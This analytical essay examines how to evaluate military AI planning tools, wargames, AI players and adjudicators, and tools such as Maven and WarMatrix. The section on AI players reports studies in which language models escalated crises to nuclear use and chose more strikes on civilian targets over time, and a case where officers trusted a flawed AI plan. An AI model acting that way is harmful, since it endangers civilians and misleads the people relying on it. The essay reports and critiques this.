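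Tools that recommend repairs or resupply can often be tested this way in peacetime, but a tool that recommends a fleet for the 2040s cannot, so its developers need partial substitutes. One is to score the tool in a second simulator that another team built from different data. If the tool's advantage disappears there, at least one of the simulators is misleading. Hillestad, Bennett and Moore (1996), in *Modeling for Campaign Analysis*, favoured a set of models with different capabilities over a single "supermodel", and wanted critical peer review and wider disclosure of methods.

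Agreement between two simulators is limited evidence that either is accurate, because both may use the same official table of hit rates. The sponsor may also have accepted the newer simulator because it reproduced the older one's answers. Developers can strengthen the check by changing the inputs that the tool's advice seems to exploit. In the drone example, cutting the hit rate to 16% would make the two purchases equal, and the buyer could then ask whether jamming could plausibly reduce it that far.

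### Testing on past wars

Analysts can test a model against past wars, whose results don't depend on a programmer's assumptions. In a backtest, they give the model the facts available at the start of a historical battle and compare its output with what happened. This can work for forecasts, such as who will win or how many tanks each side will lose. It works much less well for recommendations, because nobody knows what would have happened under a plan that was never tried, and simulating it would bring back the programmer's assumptions that the backtest was meant to avoid.

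Forecasts can also look better than they are when analysts learn something from the outcome. The Dupuy Institute tested its Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model on battalion-sized battles from the First World War, the Second World War and later conflicts. The analysts first ran each battle with the same combat effectiveness value for both sides, a number that represents advantages such as better training. They used the result to work out what the value should have been, then ran the battle again with it. They made no other adjustments, to avoid being accused of tweaking the model.

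On this basis, The Dupuy Institute concluded that the model could predict the winner of a modern battalion battle more than 90% of the time. In seven modern cases, giving the better-trained side a reasonable value, usually around two, produced the correct winner. There was only one clear failure. The model did noticeably worse on First World War battles.

The most important input to the second run came from the battle it was meant to predict, so the run is not a prediction. A value of two is also a large adjustment, since doubling effectiveness would turn either losing option in the Lanchester example into a winner. Davis and Blumenthal observe more generally that battle results make sense once a model accounts for terrain, preparation and training, but that analysts may not know those values beforehand. The Gulf War forecasters had this problem because they could count Iraqi tanks much more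 easily than they could judge the crews.

The institute's work still supports a useful hypothesis, because analysts can often tell in advance which side is better trained. A fair test would fix the value at two for that side, allow no further changes to the model, and run it on battles that weren't used to build it. The test should also compare the model with the rule that the better-trained side wins. That rule would probably have predicted the same winners in the seven modern cases. If so, the model's calculations added nothing to the forecast of who won, though they might still help to forecast losses.

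A tool built on a language model poses a further problem, because its training data probably includes accounts of how the war ended. If asked to plan the Soviet defence at Kursk, it may recommend deep minefields and large reserves because historians have praised the Soviet army for using them. A high score would then show recall of history rather than the ability to plan an unfamiliar battle.

Disguising the names and places, as Li and colleagues did in WARBENCH, makes simple recall harder. A model may still recognize a battle from its details, since few battles involve thousands of tanks attacking a bulge in the front line from two sides in summer. Researchers can ask the model to name the battle and discard the cases it identifies. This will catch only some of the contamination, because a model that cannot name a battle may still have learned its lesson from the training data. Wars that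 began after the model's training data ended avoid the problem, but they are few, and reliable records of them may stay secret for years.

A more practical check is to change a fact that decided the battle. Researchers could give the defenders no mines, or move the main attack to a part of the front where the real one never came, and see whether the recommendation changes as it should. The altered battle would have no historical outcome to score against, but a plan that still relied on the missing mines would show that the model was repeating accounts of the real battle. Human experts have read the same histories, so a fair comparison would give them the altered battle too.

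## What wargames can show

A wargame puts people on both sides, which makes it the natural test of whether a tool's plan beats the alternatives against an opponent who thinks and adapts. A combat simulation runs without human decisions, so it cannot show how an enemy who notices the plan would respond. A wargame is much less suited to showing how often the plan would win, because most organisations can play a game only a few times and somebody has to decide what each move achieves.

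### How an analytical wargame runs

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) adopts a definition by Peter Perla, a leading writer on wargames, under which a wargame uses no real forces. An analytical wargame is one that an organisation runs to study a problem, not to teach the players.

Suppose a navy wants to know whether its cargo ships could supply an island garrison during a war. Designers write a scenario that sets the date, the forces on each side and what started the fighting. One team of officers, Blue, commands the navy, and another, Red, commands the enemy. On the first move, Blue sends four ships by the shortest route, while Red, in a separate room, orders mines laid along that route. Adjudicators compare the orders and rule that the mines sink one ship and close the route for a week. Each team hears only what its side could plausibly know, then makes its next move. Afterwards,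 analysts study the record of moves and discussions and report to the office that requested the wargame.

Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force strategy official, said in a speech reported by Heckmann that the service has generally needed six months to a year to prepare a wargame, which can then last for weeks. He called the result a "Monte Carlo" of one. A Monte Carlo analysis normally runs a model thousands of times with different random numbers to see how much the results vary. If each of six moves could plausibly turn out in three ways, there are 3⁶ = 729 paths through the game, and the players see only one. If the mines had missed, Blue might have kept using the short route and never discovered that the long one needed more fuel than Blue had.

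### The adjudicator's power

Adjudicators can follow fixed rules, use their own judgement, or combine the two by letting the lead adjudicator change the result the rules give. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces this choice to Kriegsspiel, the Prussian wargame of the 1820s, whose early umpires settled each clash with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to judgement because the rules were too slow for real operations.

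Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the usual methods become unreliable for new problems with little data, such as a regional nuclear war. He blames the assumption that adjudicators are impartial controllers, because he sees them as the dominant players. In the island game, the ruling on the mines affects every later move, probably more than any order either team gives. An adjudicator who thought mines overrated would have produced a different war from the same orders. Epstein reports that Downes-Martin proposes analysing the adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as the players'.

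Downes-Martin also criticises games that treat the players' decisions as the main result. The players' reasons for those decisions are often more informative. If Blue took the short route because it believed the enemy had no mines, that belief would be dangerous in any version of the war, whereas the number of ships lost depends on one ruling in the game.

Replacing judgement with tables doesn't remove the problem, because people write the tables and can't write one for a move they haven't thought of. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* concludes that games meant to discover something new will still need human adjudicators.

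### Finding a weakness takes one game

Wargames are good at revealing enemy moves that planners hadn't considered. The most famous case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise that cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked the approaching fleet with a mass of missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded 16 American ships sunk. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what his side could do, and Van Riper stepped down in protest.

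The organisers had a reason to restart, since thousands of real troops were waiting to rehearse operations that needed a fleet. But the American victory that followed gave no evidence that the new methods of fighting the event was supposed to test would work, because the organisers had removed the enemy's best response to them. Van Riper's attack did not prove that a real fleet would sink either, because the result depended on how the simulation treated missile defences. But one run was enough to identify a danger that the navy could then investigate by other means.

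Failing to find a weakness in a plan is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose that 5% of Red teams would think of a particular devastating move. A plan may survive two games only because neither Red team thought of it, and a military would have to run 45 games with different teams to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

Games can also expose needs that no single office would notice. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023) describes a Navy game about supplying forces in a Pacific war, with more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations. The Navy concluded that the investments giving commanders the most flexibility improved resilience the most, and that many of them were fairly cheap. This finding can help a budget office decide which investments to consider, but the office would still need other analysis to work out how much of each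 to buy.

### Estimating a probability takes hundreds

A military could test whether a tool's plan was better than its staff's by playing both against equally good Red teams. If the staff's plan would win 50% of games and the tool's 60%, the military would need to play each plan nearly 400 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Those nearly 800 games would take about 30 years if each lasted two weeks and they were played one after another. If the rates were 40% and 70%, about 40 games with each plan would be enough, but few defence ministries could afford even that many large games.

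Some researchers therefore want smaller games to run as experiments. The political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider have promoted wargames for studying events too rare to observe, such as nuclear crises. An experimenter might randomly assign players to two versions of a game that differ only in the weapons available, then compare what they do. The comparison can show that a weapon changes players' behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about who would win, because the winner also depends on how the game is adjudicated.

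In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) write that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had too few baseline runs for comparison and did not adequately quantify statistical significance. Both are specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They sympathise with the designers, since human players are expensive, have different backgrounds and vary in mood from day to day. Players also tend to act more readily than real governments do.

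The small number of games matters less if the aim is to learn how people think. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie call the data from wargames "fundamentally, human data", and argue that much of the value of a game played once or twice comes from showing how players reach their decisions. An armed force could learn from such a game that its officers expect an ally to open its airfields, but not how likely the ally is to do so.

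### Games behind decisions about forces

Officials told GAO that wargames are not predictive and do not show which weapons to buy or how many. They also said that no single game should justify a major decision. People still regularly cite wargames in arguments about weapons purchases.

In the best-known recent example, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research centre, played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. Its report, *The First Battle of the Next War*, found that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios, but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. Twenty-four games is a lot for this field, and *Lights Out?*, a later CSIS study of a Chinese blockade, used 26.

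The designers changed the conditions between runs, so the share of games the defenders won depends partly on which conditions the designers chose. Winning in "most scenarios" therefore does not mean that the defenders would probably win a real war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defenders win 90% of games in which Japan lets American aircraft fight from its bases and 20% of games in which it doesn't. They would win about 78% of games in a study with 20 games of the first kind and four of the second, but 55% in a study split evenly. Neither figure reflects how likely Japan is to agree. Even if all 24 games had used identical conditions and the defenders had won 18, their true win rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 88%.

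The finding about missiles is better supported. Seth Jones of CSIS, quoted in Defense Daily, wrote that in the games the United States typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks. At the time it had just over 4,000 of its main air-launched type and about 200 of an anti-ship version. In a separate CSIS game set in 2028, American forces in the Pacific had 440 of the anti-ship missiles and used them all in three to seven days, according to slides published by the House China Select Committee.

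Using 440 missiles in three to seven days means firing about 63 to 147 a day. Even if real commanders fired at half that rate, they would run out in six to 14 days, so the conclusion that 440 would not last three weeks holds despite a large error in the game's firing rate. The number to buy is far less certain. Three weeks of firing would take 1,320 to 3,080 missiles at the full rate, or 660 to 1,540 at half the rate. The right number also depends on how many missiles hit, which the game's rules set, and on how players behave when stocks run low. According to the slides, tactics changed as the long-range weapons ran out.

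The National Interest's *U.S.-China War over Taiwan* concluded from the first CSIS study that America should expand its stock of air-launched anti-ship missiles as much as possible. The games support buying more of these missiles. Justifying "as much as possible" would require comparing them with other uses of the money, such as concrete shelters for aircraft, and a count of missiles fired doesn't provide that comparison.

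In 2020, the US Marine Corps announced Force Design 2030, a plan to prepare for war against a major power by eliminating all its tanks and cutting or reducing other types of unit. GAO repeats the Corps' account that exercises, experiments, wargames and other analysis supported the plan, but it did not examine whether the wargames justified the cuts. Retired Marine generals, including Van Riper, publicly opposed the plan and questioned the analysis behind it.

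The dispute is hard for outsiders to settle, partly because most of the Corps' games are classified. In its 2022 update, the Corps ordered unclassified summaries of the relevant games to be published. Readers can learn from these what the players concluded, but a critic would also want to know how the adjudicators ruled on the new units' survival and whether the old force had played the same scenarios. Officials told GAO that it is difficult to link any one game to a particular decision, because games work best in a series alongside other methods. This is a sensible way to do research, but it also makes a decision hard to challenge, since no single game can discredit it.

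Sponsors have an interest in the results too. GAO heard that some internal wargame teams may avoid embarrassing their superiors, and that contractors have a financial reason to please whoever pays them. Officials at one command wondered whether an aerospace contractor was using a game to promote systems it sold. Outside organisations may also lack relevant knowledge, and one could not properly adjudicate a game because it did not know about certain underwater capabilities.

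GAO found ten frameworks for wargame quality in use across the Pentagon, with 13 principles in common. It found no requirement for every organisation to deposit its results in the shared repository, and some officials who run wargames didn't know the repository existed. These gaps make it difficult to check old games against later events, or to see whether several teams reached the same conclusion. Five years after Pentagon leaders began promoting wargames, practitioners writing in War on the Rocks said they still didn't know whether the department's games were working. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have each carried out one of GAO's ten recommendations, in each case one on training. The other seven remain open, and GAO had received no update on any of them by December 2025.

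In Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, wargame designer Becca Wasser advises officials not to rely on games alone when they argue for a weapon or a way of fighting. She says participants draw different lessons from the same game.

### AI models as players

AI players could solve the problem of having too few games, because a language model can play in an hour a game that takes people two weeks. But a test against AI players is only informative if they behave somewhat like the enemy they represent, and research so far gives little reason to assume they do.

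In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models play nations in a crisis, and scored how far their actions escalated it. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human ratings, a common way to teach models to behave as people want. Epstein also cites a study from the same year in which Lamparth and colleagues compared AI players with human experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The AI responses could be more aggressive than the human ones. Published versions of the study differ on the number of national security experts who took part, giving 107 and 214.

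Those models are long out of date, but the pattern also appears in some newer work. League and Dawson report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Kenneth Payne's simulations. According to The Decoder, Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, told Politico, "We don't really know why that is." Her team suspects the training data is the cause, because books and articles about crises usually focus on conflict and escalation.

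League and Dawson expected the same behaviour and at first didn't find it. In their 2026 game, AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

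This suggests that the goal in the instructions, not the model's disposition, caused the escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Unlike Payne's players, theirs also wrote moves freely instead of choosing from a menu and, in the first two versions, set their own goals. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, covering all four combinations of free or listed moves and given or self-chosen goals. If escalation appears only when the game supplies a goal, the earlier studies measured the game's design more than the models.

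A single sentence in Red's instructions could hide the difference between two weapons mixes that a buyer is using AI players to compare. If Red launches nuclear weapons in 95% of games, two conventional forces will look almost equally bad, whatever their real merits. If Red always tries to de-escalate, both will look adequate.

The choice of model can matter as much. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models that are now old. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected harm rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that stopped after the first move would have missed this increase.

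Detailed instructions can make an AI opponent more realistic, but they also build in the designers' theory of the enemy. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russia run by an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT. The institute instructed the model to weigh strategic priorities, institutional pressures and the risk of escalation before each move. Such a game may well give officers good practice, but if the real Russian leadership makes decisions differently, winning would be little evidence that they could beat Russia.

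Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. A plan for defending Russia would have scored very well against that player because the invasion was predictable.

A forthcoming tournament should provide better evidence of how well an AI can play. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that American service members and defence civilians will play a commercial wargame against an AI opponent from December 2026 to April 2027. Strategy Robot, the company behind the AI, uses techniques from game theory, and the Marine Corps says the program adapts to its opponent instead of following a script. If it beats skilled officers repeatedly, militaries will have a strong opponent to test plans against as often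 as they want. The tournament will not show whether the game's missiles hit as often as real ones.

### AI models as adjudicators

Adjudication is the other part of a wargame that AI might speed up. Because adjudicators have the most influence over a game, small differences between their rulings could matter a lot. In an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Epstein tested how stable AI rulings are, using 378 player actions from nine games of an AI-refereed exercise he helped develop. The exercise concerns the aftermath of a real cyberattack by AI agents, so the results may not apply to rulings about ships and aircraft.

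For each action, the player estimates the chance of success and lists arguments for and against. The adjudicator sets a difficulty from 1 to 20 and a bonus or penalty, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, adjusted by the bonus or penalty, is at least the difficulty. In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60% chance and rolls a 10. The rulebook converts 60% to a difficulty of 9 and adds 2 to the roll for the player's arguments, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set both numbers itself, gave the same action a difficulty of 12 and no bonus, so the same roll failed.

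Epstein kept the actions and the die rolls fixed and asked the same AI judges to rule a second time. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| AI judge | Adjusting the rulebook's result | Ruling freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Each game had 42 actions. If changes were independent, a judge ruling freely would change about six of them on a second run, and almost no game would come out exactly the same. A judge who only adjusted the rulebook would leave a whole game unchanged 7% to 29% of the time. Switching to another company's model changed only about three percentage points more of the actions than rerunning the same model did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

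A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 action outcomes, more than one in ten. Because 24 changed from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, the number of successes rose by only eight. A military that checked only whether its AI adjudicator was too generous overall would have found almost nothing wrong.

How much this matters depends on how many rulings a conclusion is based on. One of the exercise's published findings, that a condition on releasing future AI agents is adopted, was based on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first run, and in eight of nine on one repeat. Another finding, that the next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work, was based on 15 rulings. It appeared in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and how often it appeared changed whenever Epstein reran a judge. A conclusion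 such as "the island cannot hold out" might be based on a single ruling about mines. An organiser can use the game's records to count the rulings behind a conclusion.

These results measure the stability of the rulings, not their correctness. Epstein had no right answers to compare the rulings with and no human panel, so nobody knows whether people would have been steadier. The rulebook always gives the same answer for the same estimate, but the player supplies that estimate. A player who claimed a 90% chance instead of 60% would get a difficulty of 3 instead of 9, so the rulebook would be a very poor way to judge a war despite its consistency.

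The judges also gave no useful sign of which rulings were doubtful. The four on the panel could answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. How widely they disagreed was almost unrelated to whether the panel departed from the rulebook. A staff looking for doubtful rulings could learn more by running the judge twice than from its stated confidence.

### WarMatrix

The US Air Force has begun to use AI in wargames that inform decisions about its future forces. It first used its system, WarMatrix, operationally in a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026. *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) reports that more than 150 people took part and played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of war. Physics-based models and simulations informed the adjudication.

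The Air Force says that the game gave its Secretary and Chief of Staff insights on future weapons and force design, and that WarMatrix makes wargaming faster and easier to audit. It also describes the game as an initial test of the system's operating concept. The announcement gives no results from that test, such as how often the AI's output was wrong, whether human adjudicators overruled it, or whether another run of the same moves would have led to the same insights. The Air Force may have measured these things and kept the results classified.

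It is also unclear how much WarMatrix decides without humans. Lawhead said in January that the Air Force could adjudicate a game virtually "instead of humans doing it". According to the March announcement, the system keeps human judgement central to planning and adjudication. Lawhead may have been describing a future version, and the announcement the current one. The difference matters given Epstein's results, because how stable the rulings are could depend greatly on whether a human adjusts them or a program rules alone.

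The promised audit trail is probably WarMatrix's best feature for anyone who wants to judge the results. If the system records the evidence behind each ruling, analysts can find the rulings that decided the game and change them to see whether the conclusion still holds. That would partly address Downes-Martin's complaint about adjudicators whose influence nobody examines. But the records must include the reasons for rulings as well as the results, and someone outside the sponsoring office must be able to read them.

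*Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a report that the company CodeMetal won an $80 million agreement for WarMatrix. Staff at the Naval War College, answering critics in War on the Rocks who called their methods outdated, agreed that technology can help but said that more of it does not necessarily make a game more rigorous.

### Whether thousands of games add evidence

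Stassis (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Air Force was looking for technology that could run simulations 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating a 30-day war would take a little over four minutes, and one machine could run a thousand such simulations in three days. That many runs would allow a real Monte Carlo analysis instead of Lawhead's Monte Carlo of one.

Playing more games reduces the error that comes from luck but not other errors, a point League and Dawson also make. Suppose a force would win half its wars, but the AI opponent is so predictable that the force wins 70% of its games. After 12 games, the estimate would be about 70%, give or take 26 points, a range that includes the true 50%. After 10,000 games, it would be 70%, give or take one point. The larger study would look far more convincing, but its range would exclude the true rate.

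The same goes for the search for unforeseen moves. An attack that 5% of human Red teams would think of will probably turn up if people play enough games, but it won't turn up even in ten thousand AI games if the AI never generates it. An AI might also find attacks that no human team would try. Some of these could be real dangers, while others exploit a gap in the rules, such as a ship that never needs fuel, and people who understand the weapons would have to tell them apart.

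Running many games is much more useful when analysts change the assumptions between them, as RAND's robust decision making method does with simulations. They could play each weapons mix with and without Japanese bases, at ten missile hit rates, and against several AI opponents with different goals, to see whether the same mix keeps winning.

Using AI players from several companies helps less than it may seem, because the models learned from much of the same writing. If the errors of five models had a correlation of 0.8, averaging their results would be about as good as using 1.2 independent models. League and Dawson therefore want checks from outside the models, such as games with a known mathematical solution, historical crises, and human players in the same scenario. They concede that none of these fully solves the problem for nuclear war, which has no record of real decisions to compare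 with. For a conventional fight, a military could play a few dozen games with officers and check whether the AI players choose similar moves and rank the two forces in the same order. If they don't, the results of the thousands of extra AI games depend more on the AI players than on the forces.

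## Exercises, operations and whether staffs catch errors

Exercises and operations test a planning tool together with the staff that uses it. How much good or harm the tool does depends on whether officers reject its bad plans and use its good ones. The usual reply to worries about AI errors is that a human will catch them, and exercises and operations can show whether this is true.

### What an exercise adds and what it leaves out

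Organisers of a trial such as DASH give everyone the same complete briefing, whereas the staff in an exercise has to collect information from its own units, often over poor radio links, and turn its plan into orders that people carry out.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the example of a target that requires four cruise missiles. The planning software finds two F-35 fighters that can carry two each, and two available pilots. But the software may have no record of whether those pilots are qualified to use that missile, because their squadron keeps that information itself. Somebody then has to call the squadron and ask. A trial that supplied a table of qualified pilots would not reveal this problem.

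Failed communications can also change which plan is better. Suppose each unit has a 90% chance of receiving its orders in time. A clever plan that needs six units to move together will start properly 53% of the time (0.9⁶), while a simple plan that needs two will start properly 81% of the time. Judges who only read the plans might well prefer the clever one.

Exercises leave out what matters most in choosing a weapons mix or a force structure. Crews whose tanks are ruled destroyed drive them again the next morning. The opposing force must follow safety rules and the timetable, and organisers may restrain it if it wins too early, as they did in Millennium Challenge. An exercise also ends after a few weeks, before anyone has to replace experienced crews or wait for a factory to make more missiles. It can show that a force is hard to supply, but not that the force would last through a two-year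 war.

### Experiments with human planners

The Army tried COA-GPT, the language-model planner from the StarCraft II tests, at Project Convergence from 17 to 29 July 2026. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the software let leaders draw on a shared map to show what they wanted, because it is very hard to convey intent to machines across a scattered team. The Army hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

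The DVIDS account gives no planning times, scores or error counts. It was published on the last day of the exercise, so results may follow. The next steps it lists include studying how AI changes planning staffs' jobs and what skills planners will need. This suggests the researchers were more interested in how soldiers work with the software than in scoring its plans. They could learn about both by recording each plan as the software first produced it, the changes soldiers made, and what happened when units carried out the plan.

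An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, described in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026), did produce quantitative results. Fourteen students analysed a mission by the usual methods, with minimal AI help, while a team of two built AI agents on a Palantir platform to do the same work. One agent covered the whole mission, another specialised in intelligence, a third combined their work, and a fourth turned that into a briefing.

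The 14 students took about five hours, though the times listed for their tasks add up to five and a half. The two-person team took two hours, including one to set up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the students spent about 70 person-hours and the team spent four. The saving in labor is large even if some students were idle at times.

Weist and Kepley measured quality by "equivalence" to the human products, with 100% meaning an exact match. The AI briefing scored 60%, or 90% without the slides that relied heavily on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The intelligence section, which needed such graphics, scored 30%. If the excluded slides all scored about 30% and every slide counted equally, those slides must have made up half the briefing, and the 90% would describe only the easier half.

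Equivalence to the students' work is also an odd measure of quality. Weist and Kepley thought the agents wrote clearer problem and mission statements than the students did, but the agents could not score higher for doing better, and they would get full marks for copying a student's mistake. The article does not name the scorer or say whether that person knew which briefing came from the agents. Scores from judges who didn't know, and who held both briefings to the same standard, would have been more useful. As with Thunderforge's 36%, the experiment stopped at mission analysis, before anyone had chosen a course of action.

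The British researchers Turner, Leggatt and colleagues question whether accuracy is the right thing to measure. In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, they evaluated planners and AI agents as a single system, using the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily as the scenario. They argue that complex operational plans are better or worse rather than correct or incorrect, and that people can judge them only in retrospect, so they asked whether the AI helped planners think.

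This is reasonable for a question such as how neutral countries might react to an invasion. But some questions within a plan have correct answers, such as whether the landing craft have enough fuel, and planners can find a tool stimulating even when it gets those wrong. The evaluation also used only two former planners, both members of the research team. That is appropriate for the early prototype Turner and colleagues intended, but it provides little evidence of how well an ordinary headquarters would work with such a tool.

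### Maven in the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known use of an AI planning tool in war. Most published evidence about it covers speed and volume. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

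According to Pentagon figures in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next, and unclassified use rose 38%. Peak daily use of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, rose 4,425%, to about 20 billion. Token counts are a good guide to how much computing power the Pentagon must buy, but they don't measure the quality of decisions, because an agent that rereads the same reports ten times uses more tokens than one that reads them once.

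When Breaking Defense asked what all this activity had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) also found it unclear whether the department's AI-assisted work was any good. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* breaks down part of the target total, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. These figures show what American forces aimed at, but not whether hitting those targets shortened the war or whether a staff without Maven would have chosen different ones.

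The Pentagon may hold some of the missing evidence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that a Maven user can pick an aircraft or missile, order the strike and watch its effects through surveillance feeds. If the system also stores what it recommended and what the user chose, analysts could compare strikes that followed the recommendation with similar ones that didn't.

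Critics of Maven lack the same comparison. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) used records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to examine earlier uses of Project Maven, including in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. The Somalia figures below come from a summary of that investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the rows above them.

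| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled mostly because there were more strikes, though deaths per strike also rose by about a third. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which changed the strict standard that strikes there had to meet. Special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare, so some of the "after" strikes probably involved no AI. The figures therefore cannot show that Maven caused more harm. They also do not support the claim that it reduced harm, and this was Shabibi's main point.

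### Munitions forecasts

A war could directly test a forecast of munitions use. Before the war, a planner would record how many of each missile the force is expected to fire, then later compare those numbers with the supply records. A search of public sources found no such comparison for Epic Fury.

FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy research institute, estimated that the US-led coalition fired about 5,197 munitions in the first 96 hours. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that the United States used about half its stock of three important missiles and about a third of several others. TWZ reports CSIS's estimate that the United States used more than 1,000 of its roughly 3,100 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade, according to Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take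 years to restore*, so 1,000 is nearly 12 years of purchases.

These are outside estimates because the true stocks are secret, but The Jerusalem Post reports that people familiar with classified Pentagon data told CNN that CSIS's numbers closely matched the department's. The Pentagon's inspector general has since confirmed a shortfall and put the cost of munitions used by 30 June at $22.3 billion, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). That total doesn't show which missiles planners underestimated.

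Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the war had shown the need for a better way to plan against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Evidently, Maven could help find 1,000 targets in a day without settling how many missiles to keep for day 90.

Forecasting from the opening days is risky. A planner who assumed the first day's 1,000 targets were typical would have expected 38,000 over the 38 days, almost three times the reported 13,000. To judge a tool fairly, the Pentagon would need to publish, or at least keep, a prewar forecast that gave a range for the number of each type of missile used. Even then, one war would provide less evidence than the number of missile types suggests, because a war that lasted twice as long as expected would probably make the forecasts for all of them too low.

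An accurate forecast would also not show whether the weapons mix was good. A force may fire 1,000 Tomahawks because they are the best weapon for the job, or because it has too few cheaper weapons.

### Success against one opponent

A force with the same stockpiles can be adequate against one enemy and inadequate against another. CSIS judged that enough munitions remained for any plausible scenario in the war with Iran, and that the danger lay in a future war, particularly with China. A tool that recommended firing these missiles freely could look excellent if it were tested only on the war with Iran.

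An enemy can also affect the quality of a tool's advice by affecting the information that reaches it. Suppose a tool chooses well 90% of the time when it has fresh satellite and drone images but only 40% of the time without them, while a staff using older methods chooses well 70% of the time either way. If the enemy can rarely block the images and they arrive on 95% of days, the tool chooses well 87.5% of the time, more often than the staff. If a different enemy blocks them on all but 30% of days, the tool chooses well only 55% of the time, less often than the staff. Thousands of successful recommendations against the first enemy would not reveal that the tool would do worse than the staff against the second.

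Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give similar examples from image recognition. A program trained to find tanks in European or winter scenes may fail in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may fail if only blurry ones are available in combat. They warn that such programs can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so the staff may get no sign that conditions have changed.

The software also changes between wars. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and in May it raised the number of companies that can supply them to its most secret networks from one to eight. A staff may therefore enter the next war with trust it built using an earlier model against another enemy. However, Kane and Chaudhry also write that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority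 AI projects.

### Whether people catch the errors

On 18 July 2025, officers at the US Army War College played a Pacific wargame with help from Donovan, Scale AI's planning software, which then used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team took 30 minutes of play to notice. Even then, one member defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." By Wilcox and Metcalf's account, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

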